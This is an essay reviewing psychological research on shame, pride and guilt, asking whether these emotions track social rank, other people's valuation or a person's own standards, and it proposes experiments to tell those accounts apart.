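Robertson and colleagues tried to separate what people think of themselves from what others think of them. They asked American adults to imagine working as a waiter in a bar where five waiters put their tips in a box and share them equally. The waiter needs change, so he puts his own $50 note in the box and takes out $50 in smaller notes. In one version he is alone. In another, two colleagues looking for a lost phone come in as he takes the money out, and may or may not notice. In the third, they stare straight at him. He has done nothing wrong in any version, but participants expected to feel more shame when colleagues might have seen him than when he was alone. They also expected to want to avoid eye contact and leave. They expected somewhat more shame when the colleagues stared than when they were distracted, but that difference was small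 enough to be chance. The paper reports 277 participants, though its statistical tests seem to cover only about 160.

In the other study, 57 women at a university reported shame they felt at the time. They met face to face in groups of four to six, then worked alone at computers to earn tokens worth two cents each. They could keep their tokens or put them in a common fund, which the experimenters increased and divided equally among the group. The experimenters then falsely told each woman that everyone else had given all their tokens. Next, they told a randomly chosen half of the women that nobody wanted to go on working with them because they hadn't contributed enough, and told the other half that everyone wanted to keep them.

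The women whose groups supposedly rejected them felt more ashamed (r = .37, a moderate effect). How much a woman had given made no detectable difference to her shame. Rejection had about the same effect (r = .33) among the 25 women who had given every token and so could not have held back, although with so few people the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The experiment had no neutral group, so some of the difference may be due to the warm comments that the accepted women read.

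Neither study involved a demotion. The waiters were equals who shared their tips equally, and the groups of students had no leader and no ranking. This is some evidence that people can feel ashamed without losing a position. Someone who favours a rank account could reply that being the one person nobody wants means being at the bottom. That reply is hard to rule out, but it extends rank to cover any kind of rejection, so a rank account no longer predicts anything different from a social-value account. The rejected women also read that they had let the group down, so they may have been responding to the accusation as much as to the exclusion, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about norms.

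Robertson and colleagues conclude that the true trigger of shame is other people's bad opinion of us, not our own. An attributional theorist could reply that other people's opinions are evidence about oneself. If four people who have just met a woman all reject her, she may well wonder whether something is wrong with her, even if she knows she gave all her tokens. Her shame would then come from her own judgment of herself, as the theory says.

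This reply works less well for the waiter, who knows that he isn't a thief. He might conclude that he looks like one, or that he was stupid not to tell anyone what he was doing, but neither conclusion amounts to condemning his whole self. A better reply is that the participants expected to feel embarrassment rather than shame. Avoiding people's eyes and wanting to leave the room are signs of both, and participants had only one question about shame itself. Attributional theorists can also point to people who are ashamed of things that nobody else knows. Sznycer and his colleagues explain such shame by saying that people feel it in anticipation of discovery. To test that explanation, researchers would need a failure that the person is certain nobody will discover.

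### The shame and pride displays

The shame display resembles animal submission, and both it and the pride display seem to be innate. People who have been blind from birth slump after a failure and expand their chests after a success, so they can't have learned the postures by watching others. People recognise the pride display even in places with little exposure to Western culture. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* describes studies in Burkina Faso and Fiji of people who had rarely or never left their local communities. Observers tend to take the pride display as a sign of high status and the shame display as a sign of lost status.

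Sznycer and colleagues accept that both pride and shame descend from contests over rank, so this ancestry doesn't decide between the rank and social-value accounts. It also matters little that observers infer rank from the postures, because they could do so even if the postures had another cause. For example, a rival can infer from an animal's limp that it would lose a fight, although the animal limps because its leg hurts.

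The current effects of the shame display are more informative. Landers and Sznycer describe an experiment in which observers judged a convicted criminal less guilty, and gave him a shorter prison sentence, if he looked ashamed or embarrassed than if he looked neutral. In other research, people were more willing to accept a chief executive's apology for a chemical spill when he expressed shame than when he expressed guilt or no emotion. The executive had no superior in front of him, but he needed the public's forgiveness. This fits a social-value account well, and also the second step of Fessler's account, because the executive had broken a norm. Landers and Sznycer also suggest that an ashamed person's lowered face makes him harder to notice and remember, but nobody has tested that directly.

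### How to separate rank from social value

Many findings about shame fit rank and social value equally well. Victims of torture and rape often feel ashamed, although they have done nothing wrong. Landers and Sznycer attribute this to the contempt such treatment expresses, but also say that being unable to resist may indicate low status or weakness. People are also more inhibited in front of impressive audiences. In one study, teenage girls who thought they sang badly were paid more the longer they sang, but stopped sooner if they believed their listeners were excellent singers. Excellent singers rank higher, but they are also better at hearing mistakes, and their good opinion may be worth more.

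Cases in which rank and social value move in different directions are more useful. Suppose an architect wins a promotion with an idea that a close friend told her in confidence. Everyone at the firm except the friend now looks up to her. If the emotions follow rank, she should feel proud, and almost as proud when she is with the friend. If they follow social value, she should be ashamed in front of the friend, who has good reason to stop caring about her. Durkee and colleagues offer a reason to expect such conflicts. A group gives status to people who can do a lot for all its members, whereas a friend mostly wants to know how much you care about her in particular.

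The opposite case is a demotion in which the person loses rank but is still valued as much. Suppose a village choir's best soprano drops to second when a professional singer joins. The choir is short of sopranos, so it needs her as much as before, and her friends there are just as fond of her. A rank account predicts that she will feel at least some shame, whereas on a social-value account she might be envious or disappointed but has little reason to be ashamed.

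An experiment could separate a loss of rank from a loss of social value. The self-esteem research that used forecasts of status and inclusion comes close, but the researchers did not measure shame. Suppose six strangers work together for a day for equal pay. At midday and again in the evening, each privately ranks the others by whose lead they would follow, and says how much of their own pay they would give up to help each one in an emergency. The experimenter then gives each participant false results. Some are told that they have fallen from second to fifth in the ranking, but that the others would give up as much for them as before. Some are told that they are still second, but that the others would now give up only half as much. The rest are told either that both their rank and the amount others would give up have fallen, or that neither has.

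The participants would immediately rate their shame, disappointment and envy. They could also pay to keep the results from the next group they join, which would show whether they wanted to hide the bad news. A version with good news could test pride. *How pride works* predicts that the responses pride controls will be proportional to the opportunity to become more valued. Participants should therefore pay more to publicise a rise in what others would give up for them than a rise in the ranking.

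If shame follows rank, participants should feel it when they fall to fifth place, even though the others would help them as much as before. If it follows social value, they should feel it when the help halves, even if they are still second. To test the attributional theory, the experimenter could tell half the participants that a computer had mixed up their work with someone else's, and that the others didn't know about the mix-up. These participants would have no failure to blame themselves for, so on the attributional theory their shame should largely disappear, whereas on a social-value account much of it should remain. Fessler's account allows for shame at the fall in rank, and also at the loss of help if the others say the participant broke a norm.

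## Kinds of pride: earned, arrogant, private and competitive

The studies that matched pride to other people's opinions treated it as a single emotion, but the basketball player who scored twenty points could be proud in several ways. She might think that her practice has paid off, or that she is a born athlete and the others aren't. She might be pleased that she beat her own record, or that she beat her teammate. Psychologists have written a great deal about the first contrast, between earned and arrogant pride, but the second, between meeting a standard and beating other people, matters more for whether pride needs a concern for rank. Pride can be both earned and competitive, as when a player is proud that years of practice have made her the top scorer.

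### Authentic and hubristic pride

Tracy and Robins explain pride, like shame, by what people think caused the outcome. They distinguish authentic pride, which is pride in what one did, from hubristic pride, which is pride in what one supposedly is and is often arrogant. *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023) summarises the evidence for this distinction. When researchers asked people to list words connected with pride, the words formed two clusters, one around "accomplished" and "confident" and the other around "arrogant" and "conceited". People's ratings of their own feelings of pride split in much the same way in the United States, China and South Korea.

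Tracy and Robins turned these words into two scales of seven items each. *Pride* (Dickens and Robins, 2020) reproduces both. People rate from one to five how strongly they feel each item, either now or in general. The authentic scale covers feeling accomplished, successful, confident, fulfilled, productive and "like I am achieving", and having self-worth. The hubristic scale covers feeling smug, arrogant, conceited, stuck-up, egotistical, pompous and snobbish.

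According to the theory, people feel proud only when they give themselves credit for something good. A lottery winner is overjoyed but not proud, unless she thinks she was clever to pick the number. The kind of pride depends on what people credit in themselves. Someone who thinks "I won because I practised" is crediting something temporary that she controlled, which should produce authentic pride. If she instead thinks "I won because I'm great", she is crediting something general and lasting that she did not control, which should produce hubristic pride.

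The theory thus links taking credit for a lasting quality with feeling superior, but a person can do the first without the second. Suppose a shopkeeper finds that she gave a customer too little change, runs after him, and is proud of being an honest person. She takes credit for a lasting quality, yet she need not feel smug or think that other shopkeepers would have kept the money.

Each kind of pride is also thought to have its own evolutionary function. Arrogance might help someone gain dominance by preparing them to intimidate others. A feeling of accomplishment might keep someone working at skills that others respect, which brings prestige. Tracy and colleagues call pride the emotion that motivates people to do what it takes to attain status. If that is a claim about evolutionary function, it can be true even if a proud person never thinks about status.

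### Pride and reputation on four sports teams

The best-known test of the link between pride and rank is Cheng, Tracy and Henrich's *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status* (2010). They first had 191 undergraduates rate their own pride, dominance and prestige. Hubristic pride correlated with dominance (.48) and had a weak negative correlation with prestige (−.17). Authentic pride correlated with prestige (.51) and weakly with dominance (.19), though the theory had not predicted the link with dominance.

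Proud people may overrate their own standing, so the researchers turned to groups whose members knew each other well. They recruited 91 men who had been on a university baseball, soccer, volleyball or rugby team for at least four months. Each man described his own pride and personality, then rated five randomly chosen teammates. Teammates rated men with more hubristic pride as more dominant (a coefficient of .36) but no more or less prestigious (−.01). They rated men with more authentic pride as more prestigious (.33) but no more dominant (.01).

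The correlations below are between each of the two reputations and teammates' other ratings of the same player. They give a good idea of what each reputation involved.

| Teammates' rating | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | .40 | .73 |
| Athletic ability | .29 | .57 |
| Giving advice | .12 | .56 |
| Helpfulness | −.38 | .39 |
| Cooperativeness | −.54 | .33 |

Teammates saw both kinds of men as leaders, but regarded the dominant ones as unhelpful and uncooperative.

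These results show that people who often feel accomplished tend to have prestige, but not that the feeling is about prestige or helps to bring it. Skill alone could produce the correlation, since a good rugby player has reason to feel accomplished and his teammates have reason to respect him. Respect might also cause the pride, since it is easier to feel successful among people who treat you as a success. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test cause and effect. They also mention a rival explanation, that authentic pride evolved to help people get along with each other and that prestige is a by-product. They prefer their own account, which they consider simpler, but the two studies don't rule out the other. Among the undergraduates, prestige correlated even more strongly with feeling accepted by others (.59) than with authentic pride.

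### What the hubristic scale measures

Holbrook, Piazza and Fessler (2014), in *Conceptual and empirical challenges to the "authentic" versus "hubristic" model of pride*, tested the supposed causes of authentic and hubristic pride in four studies and found evidence against both. People with high authentic scores credited their successes to effort, as predicted, but also to ability and lasting traits, which the theory associates with hubristic pride. Hubristic scores were not consistently related to any of these explanations of success, but they were associated with blaming failures on one's own shortcomings. In one study, people with high hubristic scores also tended to think they didn't deserve true credit for their successes.

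That is a strange profile for arrogance, and the wording of the scale may explain it. "Snobbish" and "conceited" are criticisms. A man who is sure that he is better than his colleagues thinks his opinion of himself is accurate, so he may deny feeling conceited. A more anxious man who talked about his promotion all through dinner, and saw that his friends disliked it, may admit to it. High scorers could then be people who know that they come across badly, some of whom feel little pride.

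Dickens and Robins combined 94 samples, about 65,000 people in all, to see what each scale correlates with. Their results raise doubts about the hubristic scale, and are more striking because Robins helped create it.

| Average correlation with | Authentic scale | Hubristic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | .50 | −.12 |
| Dominance | .20 | .42 |
| Crediting effort | .36 | −.14 |
| Crediting ability | .29 | −.02 |
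| Self-esteem | .63 | −.12 |
| Narcissism | .37 | .35 |
| Positive feelings | .66 | .04 |
| Negative feelings | −.30 | .36 |
| A separate measure of pride | .74 | .00 |

The links with prestige and dominance held up, but the theory about ability did not. However, only seven samples covered how people explained success, and Tracy and colleagues point to studies in China that mostly support the theory. People who score high on the hubristic scale have more negative feelings than others but hardly more positive feelings, although pride is supposed to be pleasant. This isn't decisive, because nearly all the samples measured how people feel in general, and someone could enjoy moments of arrogance but be miserable the rest of the time.

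Tracy and colleagues suggest an explanation for the low self-esteem: hubristic pride is partly a defence against shame, so people puff themselves up because they feel small. This may be true of some people, but it makes the scale hard to check. A man who boasts to cover his shame and a man who is ashamed of having boasted would both have low self-esteem and a high hubristic score.

Other people's ratings provide a partial check on self-reports. The athletes who called themselves arrogant also struck their teammates as dominant, so they can't have been merely reproaching themselves. But *The German Standard and Short Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales* reports that in 109 pairs of people, self-ratings agreed well with the other person's ratings for authentic pride but not for hubristic pride. People may not know when they are being arrogant, or may not say so.

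In 2023 Dickens and Murphy argued that the scales do not validly measure authentic and hubristic pride, and called for new scales based on theory. The scales' developers rejected that conclusion in *The Viability and Validity of the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales* (2023). For *How Do Laypersons Interpret the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales?* (2026), Dickens, Murphy and Duong asked 509 native English speakers what they thought the scales were about. Interpretations of the hubristic scale varied so much that Dickens and colleagues think its scores probably can't measure pride, or any other single thing.

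The dispute weakens the evidence that arrogant pride has a distinct cause and function. It doesn't undermine the ordinary idea of arrogant pride, since most people have met someone who thinks he is above others. The authentic scale is a much better measure of pride, as its correlation with the separate pride questionnaire suggests, but it doesn't record what the success consisted of. A runner who feels "successful" because she has finished her first marathon can give the same answers as one who feels "successful" because she has beaten her sister. *The ambiguity of pride* (Miceli, Castelfranchi and Pocobello, 2017) also traces some of the confusion about pride to unwarranted assumptions about its two facets.

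### Better than others, or better than before

An experimenter can separate competitive pride from pride in meeting one's own standard by changing what people compare themselves with. Gürel, Brummelman and colleagues (2020), in *Better Than My Past Self*, did this with 583 Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged between 8 and 16. Most of the children chose something that mattered to them from a list of schoolwork, sports, music and friendship. The researchers then randomly assigned them to write about a time when they were better at it than their peers, worse than their peers, better than they used to be, or worse than they used to be. Reading the instructions and writing took about fifteen minutes. A fifth group, the control, wrote about something that mattered to other children but not to themselves.

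A ten-year-old comparing himself with his peers wrote that he was much smarter than most of them and finished his work earlier. A thirteen-year-old comparing herself with her past self described getting better at horse riding by training every Saturday and having her mother film her. The children then rated their pride, their shame, and statements such as "I want to be better than my peers" from 1 to 4. The table of average ratings counts each child who made a comparison twice, once by how the comparison turned out and once by whom it was with.

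| | Pride | Wish to be superior |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison came out well | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| Comparison came out badly | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| Comparison with peers | 2.63 | 2.20 |
| Comparison with past self | 2.61 | 2.02 |
| No comparison | 2.59 | 1.90 |

Children felt prouder when the comparison came out well, with no detectable difference between those who had surpassed other children and those who had surpassed their own past selves. The wish to be superior was stronger among children who had compared themselves with their peers, whether they had come out ahead or behind. Shame, like pride, depended on the outcome, and children felt about as ashamed of getting worse as of being worse than others.

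The children who had just written about their triumphs had no stronger wish to be superior than those who had written about their failures, so the wish doesn't seem to come from pride. Thinking about where they stood among their peers seems to have been enough to prompt it. This is evidence that pride and the desire for rank can vary separately, though they might still share a circuit that responds to both kinds of success.

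The effect on the wish to be superior was small. The type of comparison accounted for only about one per cent of the variation in that wish, whereas the outcome of the comparison accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation in pride. The children who thought about their past selves scored slightly higher than the control group on the wish to be superior, but that difference could easily be chance. The task may also have influenced the answers, since a child who has just spent a quarter of an hour on being better than her classmates may agree that she wants to be better than them because the thought is fresh.

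The experiment did not stop the children who wrote about their own progress from thinking about rank. A girl who gets better at riding may also have overtaken half her riding class. When the researchers checked what the children had written, they found many comparisons both with past selves and with other children, although each group made more of the kind it had been asked for. Gürel says in the University of Amsterdam's *Compare yourself to your past self* (2022) that children may compare themselves with others even when nothing prompts them to. The result therefore doesn't prove that pride in progress is free of rank, but it does show that drawing attention to rank doesn't add to children's pride, which is surprising if pride is about gaining rank.

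Lee, Gürel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Better than you or who I used to be* that comparison with others helps to maintain narcissism in adolescence, but that comparison with one's past self does not.

People can be proud of someone even when they lose rank to that person. For example, a grandfather who taught his granddaughter chess might tell all his neighbours on the day she first beats him. The experiments in *I Feel Different, but in Every Case I Feel Proud* (2021) treated pride in oneself, in one's group and in another person as different experiences, and measured feeling bigger separately from thinking less of others. On a rank account, the grandfather may gain more standing as the teacher of a clever child than he loses as a player, but he would presumably be just as pleased if he had no neighbours to tell.

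### Praise and publicity

Praise can encourage children to compare themselves with others ("You're the best in the class") or with their own past performance ("You're really getting the hang of it"). Gürel and colleagues cite earlier research in which praise for progress led children to persist at a task and ask for harder ones. Both kinds of praise express approval, so a child could work for approval without learning to care who is best.

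Publicity seems to matter more for arrogant (hubristic) pride than for earned (authentic) pride. Tracy and colleagues describe research in which hubristic pride, but not authentic pride, led people to seek products that attract attention, though only products they would use in public. In another set of studies, authentic pride led people to buy themselves luxuries as a reward for hard work, but they felt hubristic pride while using them. A surgeon who buys an expensive watch to mark the end of her training may feel private satisfaction at first and soon start showing it off.

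Tracy and colleagues take the preference for public products as a sign that people want social approval. But people could equally want to look superior, since an expensive watch serves both purposes. Researchers could test for each motive by offering proud people a choice between something that would make others like them, such as paying for everybody's dinner, and something that would only impress others.

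Observers also judge pride by how people show it. In research that Tracy and colleagues review, people seemed more arrogant when they credited a success to ability rather than effort, and also when they appeared to be bragging. Two players can be equally pleased with scoring twenty points, but only the one who talks about it will get a reputation for arrogance. Some of the apparent difference between earned and arrogant pride may therefore come from how much people talk about their successes.

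### The joint nobody will see

Private pride is hard to explain if pride is pleasure at rising in other people's estimation. Suppose a cabinetmaker cuts a dovetail behind the back panel of a desk, so exact that he can't find a gap in it, though a rough joint would hold just as well. Nobody will see the joint once he glues the panel on, and he doesn't intend to mention it, but he is proud of it all afternoon.

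A cabinetmaker may be proud of a hidden joint because he half expects someone to find it, perhaps a restorer who takes the desk apart in eighty years. Sznycer and his colleagues explain private shame as anticipation of discovery, and private pride might work the same way. But many craftsmen would still recognise the feeling if they had cut the joint in a piece of scrap, looked it over and burned it, leaving nothing for anyone to find.

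A better answer is that he still has an audience in mind. Somebody taught him what a good dovetail is, perhaps an old joiner who ran a thumbnail along every joint and grunted when it was right. He may still be seeking that teacher's approval when he checks his own work.

The classic version of this idea is in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought that a person who had grown up without any human company could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he would have no one to serve as a mirror. We learn to look at ourselves from outside by seeing how other people react to us, and eventually we consult an imagined observer instead of our actual neighbours. Smith called this observer the impartial spectator, who is well informed about what we did and has no stake in it.

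Smith's impartial spectator explains why people can defy real audiences. Smith distinguished the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, and denied that the second comes entirely from the first. He thought that a woman complimented on her complexion while wearing make-up should take little pleasure in the compliment, because she knows it doesn't apply to her own skin. He also observed that mathematicians often care little how the public receives their discoveries, because they can be certain they are right, while poets, who can't be certain, suffer terribly over reviews. The cabinetmaker is like the mathematician, because he can check the joint himself.

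If Smith is right, the cabinetmaker has an audience, but that doesn't mean he cares about rank, because an audience can approve without ranking anyone. The old joiner may have grunted approvingly at every apprentice's work, and the cabinetmaker can imagine the grunt without imagining that anyone else's joint was worse. Smith's spectator is especially unsuited to ranking people because he is impartial and reminds each of us that we are "but one of the multitude". Smith also noted that people measure themselves against two standards, an idea of perfection and the level most others reach. He thought wise people attend mainly to perfection, which keeps them modest, and those who attend mainly to the common level tend to become arrogant.

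Someone who thinks that pride is always about rank can reply that the standard itself implicitly compares people. An adult isn't proud of tying his shoelaces, and the obvious reason is that everyone can do it. An exact dovetail counts as an achievement because most people can't cut one. On this view, "good" just means "better than most", so the cabinetmaker has been competing with other joiners all along.

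The reply is right about where many standards come from, but it doesn't show that pride requires ranking above other people. A five-year-old is proud of tying her shoelaces although everyone she looks up to can do it better. A man learning to walk again after a stroke is proud of crossing the room although almost everybody walks better than he does. Like the dovetail, these achievements were hard for the person concerned. Other people's failures are one sign that something is hard, and a person's own past failures are another. The child and the patient may well be enjoying a parent's or a nurse's approval, so the examples show pride without a favourable ranking, but not pride without an audience.

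People disagree about whether the cabinetmaker needs an audience and whether that audience ranks him. An experiment could test these questions separately. Suppose a group of adults learn to cut dovetails from a teacher they admire. They all know that beginners typically need thirty hours of practice to cut a perfect one, so nobody will think it easy. Each then cuts a perfect joint alone and burns it. Afterwards, some hear that theirs was the only perfect joint in the group, and others that everyone's was perfect. Independently, some learn that the teacher values accuracy even in hidden work, and others that the teacher has always thought such accuracy a waste of time.

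If their pride depends on rank, those told that only they succeeded should be prouder. If it depends on imagined approval, those told that the teacher is indifferent should be less proud. If neither piece of news makes a difference, they are probably judging the joint by a standard that has become their own. Asking them how proud they feel would make the researcher an audience, so it would be better to leave them alone with more wood and no pay, and see who cuts another joint.

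Even after the last result, defenders of the imagined-audience theory could say that the audience is now so abstract that no real person's opinion affects it. It would then be hard to say how imagining an audience differs from simply having a standard. The theory would remain plausible as an account of how people acquire their standards, and Byrnes's suggestion that such pride is a kind of approval people give themselves is close to it. But the theory would no longer predict anything about what the cabinetmaker wants this afternoon.

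Someone with no concern for rank could therefore still feel pride in meeting a standard, whether or not they imagine somebody approving. This kind of pride accounts for much of what the authentic pride scale measures, but not all, because people also feel accomplished when they win. Someone unconcerned with rank could not feel competitive pride, which requires caring about coming out ahead, or arrogance, if arrogance means pleasure in being above others. But competitive pride could still exist without an innate status drive, because people can learn to love winning.

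## Guilt and its weaker tie to standing

People can feel guilty about things that nobody will find out, just as a cabinetmaker can be proud of a joint that nobody will see. Suppose Maria tells her friend Ben that she is busy on the Saturday he moves house, then spends the day reading. She later hears that he carried everything down four flights of stairs by himself. He believes her excuse and thinks no worse of her, but she feels guilty. People typically feel guilt when they have harmed or failed to help someone whose welfare they should have given more weight. It makes them want to confess and repair the damage, so Maria might admit that she was never busy, or offer to paint Ben's new flat.

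The urge to confess is hard to explain if guilt protects rank. Ben's opinion of Maria hasn't changed, and learning the truth would probably lower it, so guilt that protected her standing should make her keep quiet.

### How much weight a friend deserves

In Sznycer's theory, shame concerns how much weight other people give to our welfare, and guilt concerns how much weight we give to theirs. Sznycer argues that relatives and friends matter to us even when they can neither reward nor punish us, because our ancestors did better when such people did better. Giving their welfare too little weight therefore harms our own interests, and guilt corrects this mistake by making us give it more.

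Some invented numbers show how this could work. Giving up her Saturday would cost Maria 40 points of wellbeing, and her help would be worth 100 points to Ben. If *w* is the weight she gives to his welfare relative to her own, she helps when

*w* × 100 > 40.

With *w* at 0.3, Ben's benefit counts for only 30, so she stays home. But suppose his welfare matters enough to her own long-term interests that *w* should be 0.6. Then staying home saved her 40 points and lost her 60. Guilt raises *w* to 0.6, and the next time he needs the same help, she goes. She would still refuse if it cost her 70, and shouldn't feel guilty for refusing.

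Maria could also have misjudged how much Ben needed her help. Perhaps her *w* was already 0.6, but she thought he had hired movers and that her help would be worth only 50 to him. She would have counted that as 30 and again stayed at home. In this case guilt corrects her estimate of his need. Sznycer cites evidence that guilt follows accidental harm more than deliberate harm, which makes sense on this account because someone who hurts an enemy on purpose has no mistake to correct.

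The calculation doesn't include Ben's rank. The theory predicts guilt even if the victim never notices, is a baby who can't retaliate, or has no friends who might think badly of the culprit. Other findings that Sznycer reviews separate guilt from standing. People feel ashamed of being unattractive, which can harm them socially, but they don't feel guilty about it. Guilt also makes people less willing to work with partners more productive than themselves, who would give more than they got. Someone eager to gain status should welcome such partners. In other experiments, making people feel guilty increased generosity only among those who were normally selfish. Perhaps the generous people already gave others enough weight, though they may have had less room to give more.

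### Guilt in close relationships

Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton (1994), in *Guilt*, argued from a review of the research that guilt happens between people as much as inside them. They found it strongest in relationships where each person expects the other to care, and thought it strengthens these relationships by making people treat each other well. Guilt also helps the less powerful partner get their way, whereas dominance would help the more powerful one. For example, a grandmother with no money or authority can make her successful son feel guilty enough to come to lunch by mentioning that last Sunday was quiet.

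Baumeister and colleagues noted that people can feel guilty merely for being better off than others. An employee who keeps her job when her colleagues lose theirs may feel guilty although she did nothing to them. Her guilt is hard to explain as a correction of how much weight she gave their welfare. It is also hard to explain by a desire for rank, because she has risen relative to those who left.

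*The exemplary social emotion guilt* (De Hooge, 2012) reports five experiments in which people felt less guilty, and did less for the victim, when somebody else had repaired the damage. If guilt exists to protect relationships, it should instead persist until the guilty person has done something for the relationship. Suppose Maria's brother paints Ben's flat. Maria feels less guilty, even though she has done nothing for the friendship and looks rather worse beside her brother. This result is awkward for Sznycer's account too, because the brother's work doesn't change how much weight Maria gives to Ben. The simplest explanation is that guilty people partly want the harm undone, no matter who undoes it.

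### Whether guilt needs an audience

In 2002 Smith and colleagues reported that public exposure increased shame more than it increased guilt, which suggested that guilt is the more private emotion. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Public Exposure and Moral Beliefs*, repeated the first of the original studies with 1,272 people. They varied whether a misdeed stayed private or was exposed to possible disapproval, and separately varied moral beliefs about it. Leaving aside variation due to the study's other factors, exposure explained 14 per cent of the variation in shame and 13 per cent in guilt, while moral belief explained 33 and 36 per cent. Zhang and colleagues counted this as a failed replication because exposure affected the two emotions about equally.

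The failure removes a well-known piece of evidence that an audience matters less to guilt than to shame. Guilt can be stronger in public and still occur in private, so the failure doesn't show that guilt requires an audience. Sznycer cites other research in which people felt guilty, but not reliably ashamed, about wrongs that nobody else knew of. Exposure can also increase guilt without any concern for standing. If Ben's sister saw Maria in her garden, Maria has done Ben more harm, because he has a sore back and will soon also be hurt by his friend's lie.

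*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 7,978 people chose between a selfish and a more generous division of real money with a stranger. Some chose privately, knowing how each option would affect the stranger. Others could find this out for free but could also choose without looking. A third group had full information, and their choices were published online for other participants to see. Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, reports that 60 per cent chose the generous option with full information, compared with 41 per cent when they could avoid finding out. Publishing the choices made almost no difference to how generous people were.

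The published choices appeared under pseudonyms, so they could hardly affect anyone's reputation. In *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho accepts that observers who can later act on someone's reputation might have a much stronger effect, and cites a meta-analysis that found a small positive link between being observed and generosity. The private choices are more informative because most people gave up money for a stranger who would never learn who they were, which a desire for rank doesn't readily explain.

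Molho and colleagues attribute this generosity to guilt, but they varied information rather than guilt, and people may have given out of kindness or a sense of fairness. The effect of avoidable information does suggest guilt. Someone who only wanted the stranger to do well would look, since looking was free, while someone who wanted to take the money without feeling bad had a reason not to. People who reported being more prone to guilt than to shame also responded more strongly to the information.

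### Making it up to the victim

Guilty people seem to be more selective in their generosity than someone trying to mend a damaged reputation, who might be generous to everyone. *Guilty feelings, targeted actions* reports five experiments by Cryder, Springer and Morewedge in which guilt made participants share more only with the person they had wronged, and only when that person could notice.

Making amends can even be unfair to others. De Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues (2011), in *What Is Moral About Guilt?*, induced guilt by several methods and found that it led people to favour their victim in ways that disadvantaged others around them but not themselves. Suppose Maria has three concert tickets, meant for herself, Ben and another friend. To make amends to Ben, she gives him both spare tickets so that he can bring his girlfriend. She keeps her own, and the other friend is left without one.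 Sznycer points out that guilty people do make sacrifices themselves when only they and their victim are present.

This pattern is evidence against the idea that guilt serves to impress people in general, because the friend who lost her ticket will not be impressed. But the finding that the victim had to be able to notice suggests that guilty people want more than the victim's welfare. They may want forgiveness, or to keep the relationship. In either case they would want the goodwill of one particular person, who may rank far below them, as when a manager feels guilty toward her most junior assistant.

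### Overlap with shame, and the value of being forgiven

Guilt and shame often occur together. The manager who forgot the funeral of her assistant's father probably felt both, and people asked to rate the two emotions may not separate them carefully. Some small-scale societies have no word for guilt. This is a reason not to assume that the two English words refer to two systems in the brain, though people in those societies may still feel guilt.

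Some evidence suggests that guilt and shame can occur or change separately. *Pain(less) cleansing* reports that watching another person in pain reduced guilt but not shame. It also reduced sadness, however, so the effect wasn't specific to guilt, and shame may be harder to change. *Shame Proneness and Guilt Proneness* compared five questionnaires based on different theories and found that their guilt scales measured much the same thing as each other, as did their shame scales. But psychologists often write guilt items about making amends and shame items about hiding or feeling worthless, so some of this separation may come from how the questionnaires are written.

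Guilt may also have evolved because it helps a person's standing. The prospect of guilt can stop someone from cheating, but guilt afterwards leads people to confess and accept punishment, which others could exploit. In *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*, the philosophers Ramsey and Deem (2022) argue that our ancestors didn't exploit guilty people because empathy had evolved first. Guilt is painful, and seeing someone in pain is unpleasant, so other people became less angry and wanted to end the suffering. They forgave the guilty person and let him cooperate with them again.

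A critic replied in the journal Philosophy of Science that this explanation would work just as well for shame. In the mock trials that Ramsey and Deem cite, some defendants showed remorse by crying or lowering their eyes, which could express guilt or shame. The critic also argued that shame probably evolved before guilt. If empathy already led people to forgive the ashamed, a second painful emotion with the same effect would have been less likely to evolve. People might instead learn guilt from their culture, perhaps building on the distress they feel as children when others are distressed.

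*The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt* reports an experiment in which researchers blamed one member of each pair of friends or strangers for failing a joint task, then had the participants divide a reward. The guiltier the blamed people felt, the more they gave, whether their partner was a friend or a stranger. But partners punished people more when they looked guilty. Ramsey and Deem's account would lead one to expect the opposite, although a guilty look may have confirmed who was at fault, and the partners had little time to forgive anyone.

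Even if Ramsey and Deem are right, their claim is about why guilt evolved, not about what guilty people want. The standing a guilty person regains is mostly being accepted as someone to cooperate with, which even the group's lowest-ranked member can have.

### A secret harm to a stranger

Maria could lose a friend by harming Ben, so a cleaner test would involve a victim who can do nothing for the culprit. A man passing through a distant town knocks the mirror off a parked car. Nobody sees him, and he will never meet the owner. If guilt is a concern for rank or reputation, he should feel relieved. If it protects relationships, he has none to protect here, so Sznycer's theory predicts little guilt unless people give some weight to everyone's welfare by default. If guilt is a response to having harmed someone, he should still feel bad, and might leave money under the windscreen wiper.

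The existing experiments each have part of this design. Most people were generous to strangers in private, but they hadn't harmed those strangers first. The people blamed for the failed task gave more to strangers if they felt guilty, but those strangers knew what had supposedly happened.

Researchers could test whether guilt depends on standing by having volunteers play a game that earns money for a stranger in another city. In some sessions, a mistake that is easy to make costs the stranger $10. Afterwards, the volunteers can anonymously give some of their own pay, which goes either to the person they harmed or to a different stranger. Either recipient sees only an ordinary payment. The researchers need only the total for each session, so even they don't have to know who gave what. If the volunteers give more to the person they harmed, concern for rank or hope of forgiveness is unlikely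 to be the reason. They might not, since earlier work found that guilty people were generous only when the victim could notice. They could still feel guilty, so the researchers should also collect anonymous ratings of guilt.

### Which norms guilt could support

An agent with no concern for rank could follow many norms out of guilt. It would have a reason to drive carefully, return a lost wallet and admit a mistake before someone relied on it. It would also have less reason than an ashamed agent to hide what it had done. In Sznycer's example, someone who would feel only shame might have an affair and conceal it, while someone who would also feel guilty might not have the affair.

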